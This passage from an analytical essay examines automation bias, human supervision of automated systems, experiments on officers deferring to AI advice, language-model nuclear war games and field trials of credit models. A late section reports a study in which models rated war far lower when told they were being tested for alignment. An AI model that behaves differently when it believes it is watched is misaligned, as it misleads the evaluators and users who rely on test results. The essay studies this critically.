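Scharre expects people to do better here because they differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Variation between judges or underwriters is a fault when each case is taken alone, but it protects against everyone failing together. Still, *r* is not zero for people either. Loan officers who trained at the same bank and read the same news in a property boom may all lend too much. Scharre gives no measurements of the correlation for soldiers or machines, so his argument shows why copies are dangerous but not how much safer a human force would be.

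Separate devices do not necessarily fail independently either. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. In 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of the generators.

### Tight coupling and flash war

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described how small faults combine. He focused on systems whose parts affect each other in ways their operators do not expect, and which are "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. He argued that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable.

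His main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where in March 1979 the pumps that supplied cooling water to the steam generators stopped. The backup pumps started, but workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, so no water got through. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, letting water escape from the reactor. All this took 13 seconds. By Scharre's account, the operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Meanwhile, misleading readings led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that were keeping it cool. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

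Each fault was minor and preventable, but Perrow argued that nobody could have listed all the ways such faults might combine. However, his theory predicts an eventual accident without giving a rate, so no period of safety can refute it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, notes that scholars of military technology also draw on a rival school, which studies "high reliability organizations". Researchers in this school point to places such as aircraft carriers, where crews run dangerous machinery with few serious accidents, and they credit training, backups and prompt reporting of small mistakes. Commercial aviation also seems to support their view, since airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become much safer.

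Scharre's idea of a "flash war" extends the danger to opponents' systems. His model is the stock market, where automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he observed that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast.

A small calculation shows how this could happen without a bug on either side. Suppose side A's software answers each move with one 0.9 times as strong, and side B's with one 1.3 times as strong. Against a copy of itself, A's software calms things down. Against B's, each exchange multiplies the strength of the moves by

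0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

At ten exchanges a second, the first move grows more than 2,500-fold in five seconds. Diplomats who followed the same rule at one exchange a day would take seven weeks to reach that level, and someone might question their actions in that time. A's engineers cannot find the problem by testing, because B keeps its software secret.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that competition pushes militaries in this direction, since a side that makes worse but faster decisions can force the other to speed up. He expects machine control on that scale to take decades, if it happens. The danger also depends on what limits the pace of a fight. In a cyberattack or at short range, faster decisions bring faster escalation. A long-range missile takes many minutes to arrive however quickly a computer ordered the launch, so the defender gains less by responding within a second. People can also make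 a crisis worse, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania blames investors who sold in alarm for deepening the 2010 crash.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The usual answer to these dangers is to have a person supervise the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person is likely to fail. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable. The designers then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

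The operator is badly prepared to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and she takes over when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

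People are poorly suited to watching for rare errors. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers may require a written log to keep operators alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a loan model makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions and each check takes a minute, a loan officer will work more than four 40-hour weeks, on average, for every error she could catch.

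Even perfect attention would not be enough. A computer can weigh more factors than the operator, and faster, so she cannot check its steps as it goes and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge asked how the operator could judge this if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and called the operator's job "an impossible task". The task is less hopeless when the reviewer has information of her own, as a loan officer does if she has visited the bakery applying for the loan.

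Automation can also hide a failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. Two years after Bainbridge's paper, an engine lost power on a China Airlines jumbo jet. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which concealed the problem from the crew. When they disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a steep dive.

Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. If a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Her last irony was that the most successful systems,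 which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits much of this theory. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

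The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and some analysts blame a loss of basic skill. One crash is not enough evidence to separate the effect of lost skill from that of panic, or of controls that did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, notes that automation has made air travel much safer overall. Automation could prevent far more accidents than it causes and still leave pilots worse at handling rare emergencies than they used to be.

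### Too much trust, then too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A supervisor may act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described a simulator study in which every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the pilots said in interviews that they would never do this on such an alert alone. Experts and beginners both show the bias, and training does not easily remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it largely to how people with several things to do divide their attention. They look less at whatever seems to be working on its own, which is sensible when the machine is right but can lead them to miss its errors.

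Parasuraman and Victor Riley had earlier used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean ignoring it or switching it off. Disuse often begins with false alarms. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and an alarm detects 99% of hostile aircraft but also goes off for 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 aircraft, it will sound for 99 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones. About ten alarms in eleven are therefore false, and a crew can learn from experience to ignore them. Trust also drops sharply after the machine's first visible error and recovers slowly, even if the machine is still more accurate than the person.

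Operators' pride in their own skill can also lead to disuse. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

Automation bias makes a supervisor miss more of a machine's errors, and distrust makes her overturn more of its correct decisions. The same supervisor can trust the machine too much until it makes a visible mistake and too little afterwards, and neither reaction helps her identify which decisions are wrong.

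### What a supervisor would need

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks supervision into parts that can fail separately. To notice a problem, a supervisor must have the relevant information, pick it out and interpret it correctly. To act on it, she needs the authority and skill to intervene, and intervention must still be possible. If any of these is missing, she is responsible for decisions she cannot control.

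Supervisors often lack information because some faults show only in combined results. Suppose economic conditions change and the default rate on a bank's approved loans rises from 2% to 3%. An officer who handles 200 approved loans a year will see about six defaults instead of four, an increase she cannot tell from bad luck, however carefully she reviews each file. The bank, with 100,000 loans, will see 3,000 instead of 2,000. Gaube and colleagues therefore want other people to monitor combined results over days or weeks, with the power to retrain or withdraw the model.

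A supervisor's information may also come from the same source as the machine's, in which case the correlation formula applies to the two of them. If a faulty radar misleads both the software and the officer, the officer's approval adds almost no protection against error. To catch this kind of error, a supervisor needs a second source, such as a radio call to the aircraft.

Even a supervisor who understands the problem may not have time to intervene. Scharre calls the chance to grab the wheel in dense traffic at motorway speed "merely the illusion of control", particularly if the driver has stopped paying attention. An attentive driver at low speed could use the same wheel and brake to prevent a death. A person who approves each shot may still approve the first wrong one, but can then stop the second. Gaube and colleagues warn that live supervision may be infeasible for groups of AI systems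 that act on each other's output, because problems may arise from their interactions and be hard to interpret. Employers can also give supervisors less time than the technology allows, for instance by rewarding them for accepting outputs quickly.

### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, people tend to blame the supervisor. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

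At Three Mile Island, managers had known for weeks about problems with the filters in the water system but kept the reactor running. The control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed to know. Yet a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic causes, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. After the Air France crash, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block those sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on that aircraft.

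American aviation rules make it likely that the pilot will be blamed for a crash. They hold the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Regulators certify an autopilot on condition that it gives the pilot a set time to take over. If it does so and the pilot then fails, the autopilot counts as having worked correctly, which leaves human error as the only explanation for the crash.

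Operators do not always take the blame. Blame fell on the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error that implied it had not, so they repeated the dose. Elish points out that patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign of the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines immediately and they had some chance, however small, to prevent it.

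Elish chose a few famous accidents, so she cannot say how often this happens. She also does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. But her cases weaken the argument that having a human supervisor guarantees that someone can answer for the decision. The Air France pilots could answer for pulling the nose up, but not for leaving the old sensors on the aircraft.

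## Experiments on military decisions

In an experiment, researchers can give an officer wrong advice to see whether she follows it, which would be unsafe in a real operation. Because they know the right answer, they can count her mistakes. Other experiments put a language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, in the commander's place and record how often it chooses force. Those results are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the right answer in a simulated nuclear crisis.

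### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

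On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. When they received advice, they changed their answer 23% of the time. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted them about half the time regardless of their skill, so they probably changed their answer in a little under half of those cases.

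Reliance on the AI varied with how much people knew about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. They estimate that people with the lowest score changed their answer on AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

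The curve shows how much people relied on the AI but not who relied on it well, because the measure counts both changes that correct a mistake and changes that introduce one. When advice is right only half the time, someone who rarely changes her answer avoids bad advice but also misses good advice. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

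In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they analysed wrong and right advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

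The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain this but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI. The cadets were students who had not yet commanded anyone in combat.

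The paper's result on distrust looks doubtful. It reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. But the AI gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject it around nine times in ten. The figure is probably this high because the paper counts advice as followed only if the participant changed her answer. A cadet who was already right and then heard the AI agree therefore seems to count as having rejected its advice. If so, the 45% figure is a poor measure of how often cadets would dismiss a correct warning.

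### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes feel higher. Before the task, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Each of the 12 trials then went as follows:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed up for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians.
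2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with her.
4. She answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, but not that it was agreeing and disagreeing at random.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
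|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The online participants' final answers were worse than chance in the trials where the robot disagreed. Most of their first answers were right, so reversing two-thirds of them lowered their accuracy. But the robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so the loss across the whole task was smaller than the table suggests.

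The robot's appearance had little effect. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers for a talking humanoid and 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed text. Their initial identification had a larger effect, as they were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. This suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. That describes the outcome fairly, but the participants' behaviour was not obviously unreasonable. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Because the robot's advice was random, the study could show only the harm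 that deference does. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, a student who always deferred to it would have raised her accuracy from 72% to 90%.

Still, an officer may get no better feedback than these participants did. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a military may assume that the people it kills are combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Bad advice would then look as accurate as good advice in its records. Warning people that the machine is fallible evidently does little to help.

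Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments made their own decision before seeing the machine's, as is often proposed, but many still changed their decision to match it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, because such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Giving people something to check may help more. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could look at the wings again, but in the drone task the symbol had disappeared and they had to rely on memory.

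People seem warier when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But these were written responses, and what people write may differ from what they do, as it did for the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert.

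### Battle plans by staff and by software

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH, in which staff and software both draw up plans for the same kinds of military problem. In the second trial, in 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The programs, which took only two weeks to develop, were about as accurate as people. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster than staff, but that some of its plans would not work and people would have to keep checking them.

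The U.S. Air Force reports that in the third trial, staff typically took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48% of their options were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best program's options were usable. The officer in charge said his team had seen no hallucinations, which are plausible information that the AI made up. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning programs made subtle errors.

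The speed advantage is so large that it is hard to doubt. The gap in quality is less certain, because the Air Force compared typical human performance with the best program's. The best of several programs will usually look better than a typical one, partly by luck. A fair comparison would be between a typical program and a typical planning team, or between the best of each. "Usable" is also a low standard. A plan can allow enough fuel and time for every aircraft and still be a bad idea, for instance because it provokes a wider war.

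Faster planning also leaves more plans to check. If an officer spent 30 seconds on each of 6,000 plans, she would need 50 hours to review what the software produced in one hour. In practice she would look only at the few plans the software ranked highest, so she would depend on its ranking. With 97% of plans usable, about 180 of the 6,000 would still fail, and anyone looking for them would face Bainbridge's problem of watching for rare errors.

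In one case in the second trial, 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. So one fault accounted for at least two-thirds of the bad recommendations. A fault like that can spoil hundreds of plans at once, but an engineer can also remove it from all future plans with a single correction, which nobody can do with the habits of a planning staff.

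### Early war games with language models

In the DASH trials, the software proposed plans that officers could reject. Researchers have also let language models decide on their own how a country should act in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, acted for invented nations. Their options ranged from sending messages and negotiating trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose serious violence or a nuclear strike.

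Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models also changed their decisions markedly with the wording of the scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

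However, we can't tell from the comparison who was right. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile has a correct answer, but nobody knows whether firmness or restraint would have ended the imaginary crisis sooner. We can't rely on the experts' intuition to decide this either, because nobody gets practice and feedback in wars between nuclear powers. More aggressive decisions may well be worse, given the harm such a war would do, but that judgement depends on the stakes, which the experiment did not measure.

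These results are also old. GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out in 2023, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The results are useful mainly as a baseline for the 2026 experiments.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

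On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a list of actions described in words that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, in which the program, with a small probability, replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell that this was a mistake.

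The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four levels.

| | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages come from few games. If a game against a copy counts twice, each model played 14 times, so Gemini's 7% is one game and GPT-5.2's 14% is two. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and the accident rule pushed it to the top. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. The second column may also overstate how often the models used weapons, because it counts every action at that level or higher, and Payne ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the actual use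 of tactical weapons.

Two findings don't depend on how one reads the table. First, in 21 games no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. Second, in games with a deadline GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won six of eight, whereas in games without one it crossed that threshold only 17% of the time and won none.

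GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict its change in behaviour. In one game it had mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini noted that it often threatened stronger action than it took. On the 19th and final turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

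The design also encouraged escalation. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and at least one happened in 86% of the games. Every game had a winner. Some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A side about to lose at the deadline had little reason within the game to hold back, because nothing happened after the last turn, whereas a real leader would still have a country to lose. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of.

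No people played these games, so the results do not show that human leaders would have been more restrained. Payne rightly says that the rates of nuclear use are remarkably high by historical standards, but past leaders knew that the weapons were real. People playing the same game, with the same deadline and nothing at stake, might also launch on the last turn.

### Asking the same question again

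*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team put real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models then recommended one of a fixed set of options. In an escalation scenario, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

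The models chose a nuclear option from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of the time. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats, which made up 22% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rate of actual nuclear use (1.9%) but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

These rates are far below Payne's. The models differ, but the set-up probably matters more. Jensen's team asked for a single recommendation, whereas Payne's models had to win a contest over many turns, each with a chance to go one step further. A model could recommend nuclear use in 2% of single decisions and still reach it fairly often in a long crisis. If each of 20 turns carried an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be

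1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Real turns are not independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely. This is therefore only a rough guide to how both results can be true.

Small changes to the question also changed the models' answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a stereotype or a reasonable view of a weak state's strategy, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their design. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the team added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. The team also cites earlier work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

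Even without any change to the facts, the models often disagreed with themselves. The team asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. That sounds worse than it is. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would match itself in all five runs only about 44% of the time, because

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

But if every prompt were like that, at least four of the five answers would match for about 84% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so the models probably answered consistently on some scenarios and came close to choosing at random on others. Some of the variation may come from the order of the options, which the team shuffled on every run.

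Unlike Meehl's formulas, a language model on its usual settings can answer the same case differently each time, which weakens the argument that automation removes inconsistency. An army that replaced an officer with a model would exchange one kind of inconsistency for another, though the model's is at least easy to detect. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation, but if she asks five times and gets three different answers, she knows that the advice is weak. Five matching answers are less informative, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

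*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The scenarios combined high and low values of five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, so these models were mostly reluctant to start a war.

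Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average fell to about 7, and it fell for all 20 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 27 to almost zero. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mostly because success and domestic support counted for less. The weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

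Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the experiment could not have shown that they were. People also behave better when they know they are being tested. But a defence ministry that tells a model it is in a safety test will probably see more peaceful answers than its officers will get when they use the model. The ministry could avoid part of the problem by leaving out the announcement and varying the facts systematically, as Chupilkin did. It would still be testing the model on invented wars, and a model may recognise a test without being told.

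## Field trials and loan records in bank lending

A bank that approves a loan eventually finds out whether the borrower repays, whereas a defence ministry cannot check whether a language model was right about a fictional war. Large lenders also handle so many applications that a few have randomly assigned each one to a person or a machine. The machines have mostly done better, but human judgement helps when people know facts about a borrower that no database contains.

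### From application to decision

To build a credit model, a statistician takes a lender's old loans, lists what the lender knew about each borrower at the time, and finds the weights that best predict who defaulted. In logistic regression, a standard method, the weighted facts add up to a number *z*, which the model converts into a probability of default:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the bakery near the roadworks has a *z* of −2.2, or a 10% chance of default, before the model includes last year's fall in sales. The fall adds 0.8, which raises *z* to −1.4 and the chance of default to about 20%.

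Whether 20% is too high depends on the money at stake:

expected profit = (1 − *p*) × interest earned − *p* × loss on default

If the bakery borrows £40,000 and repays it, the bank earns £4,000 after its own costs. If the bakery defaults, the bank sells the ovens and still loses £20,000. At *p* = 20%, the bank expects to make

0.8 × £4,000 − 0.2 × £20,000 = −£800

The bank breaks even when *p* is 4,000/24,000, or about 17%, so it sets its cut-off there. The bakery's *p* is above the cut-off, so the system refuses the loan.

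The loan officer knows that sales fell because of roadworks that have now finished. The model's 20% chance of default is an average over businesses whose sales fell for many reasons, some of them harmless. If she is right to ignore the fall, the chance of default goes back to 10% and the expected profit becomes £1,600. Depending on the lender's rules, she may be able to correct the score, reverse the refusal or offer a smaller loan, or she may have no say.

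### The missing outcomes

When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, a rate of 5%. The bank can't tell from its records whether the other 300 would have defaulted at a rate of 40%, in which case it was right to refuse them, or at 10%, in which case it turned away good business.

Loan officers' overrides are hard to score because a bank sees how a loan turns out only if it lends the money. Meehl's test counts how often an officer is right when she departs from the formula, so it works when she approves someone the model would have refused, but not when she refuses someone the model would have approved. To check those refusals, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people she turned down. It could check the model's refusals in the same way, but if it expects to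 lose £800 on each loan, 100 loans would cost about £80,000.

If people and a machine each receive a random half of the loan applications, the halves are alike at the start, so researchers can fairly compare the profit each side makes on the loans it chooses. They still cannot tell whether the refused applicants deserved loans.

### Car loans: underwriters against an equation

The most direct comparison comes from an American company that finances car purchases. From 2013, it randomly assigned each application either to a human underwriter, who assessed and priced the loan, or to an automated system that did both. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the automated system's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

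The trial covered about 2 million applications and produced about 140,000 loans, according to Jansen and colleagues. The borrowers mostly had poor credit records and paid around 19% interest. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, compared with 29.1% for the machine's. About 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, compared with 21.9% of the machine's. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated the remaining payments. But among loans that had reached full term, the profit gap was almost as large, at 2.5 percentage points.

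The machine was fairly simple. Jansen and colleagues explain that it put each applicant's details into a regression equation. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set one interest rate for each tier. The trial therefore compared a precise formula with people applying a coarse one, and better guidelines might have closed some of the gap.

The underwriters also had a reason to make bad loans, because they earned commission and had to compete for each loan. Car dealers offered it to several lenders and took the best bid. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and underwriters made unusually many risky loans just below that threshold. Three years later, the machine's loans just below the threshold had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The underwriters may have understood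 the risk, in which case the company could have solved part of the problem by changing how it paid them.

The next table shows how far the machine's profit exceeded the underwriters' for different borrowers, in percentage points.

| Debt relative to income | Poor credit score | Middling credit score | Good credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Low | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

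The machine outperformed people in all nine groups, with the largest gap among the riskiest borrowers. This fits poorly with the common view that a computer can handle routine applicants while difficult ones need a person. Jansen and colleagues describe people and machine as performing similarly on low-risk, simple loans. That seems to understate the machine's lead, since the gap for the safest borrowers in the table is close to the overall average.

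The company's profit also does not measure how well borrowers fared. The machine charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest. Fewer of its borrowers defaulted, so it was not simply lending to riskier people at a higher price. It made about as many loans as the underwriters did, so it was not much more selective either. Only about 7% of the applications led to a loan. The rest ended in a refusal or a losing bid, and the trial cannot show how many of those applicants would have repaid.

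### Giving lenders a slider

The car company's machine worked without human input. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) examined whether a person can improve on a model's recommendation. They studied suppliers that sell on credit. A flour mill that lets a bakery pay a month after delivery, for example, is lending it money, usually without interest.

The trial covered 428 such lenders, with an average of more than 7,000 borrowers each. All of them used Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores each borrower and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit if they had private information about the borrower. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

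Lenders with the slider departed further from the model. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards borrowers with lower scores. Even so, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the other group. The improvement came from private firms without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with such accounts.

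The slider made late payment worse where several suppliers were competing for the same borrower, perhaps because lenders relaxed their limits to win business. But orders rose by 68% more than in the other group. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that total lending did not increase, unless the orders came too late in the study to show up as credit.

The results call for caution because the researchers followed the loans for only two months and mostly measured late payment, which often ends with the borrower paying. They also did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, so the social media result could be partly due to luck. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Lenders without the slider still had some freedom, as actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The trial therefore compares more discretion with less,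 and does not show how the model would do with no people involved.

Automated decisions seem to work better when a case is complicated, and human judgement when the relevant facts are missing from the data. This could explain why people did worst with difficult borrowers in the car trial, while the slider helped most with firms the model had little data on. A risky car buyer usually has a long record of debts and missed payments, and an equation combines such facts better than a person does. A small firm with no published accounts may have hardly any record, but its supplier talks to the owner every week.

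Instructions may also affect how well officers use a model. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. In the drone-strike experiment, telling participants that the robot could be wrong did not stop them from deferring to it. Encouragement may have worked better on loan officers because they have a file they can check.

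*The value of Man in AI and Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. People alone made its lending decisions until 2020, and AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has processed every application and a loan officer has made the final decision. The officers write comments about such things as a borrower's family support, referrals or the story behind a lawsuit. The company's managers presumably thought the AI was missing something, but comparing default rates between the periods would not prove them right, because the pandemic changed business conditions in the meantime.

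### A score that made committees work harder

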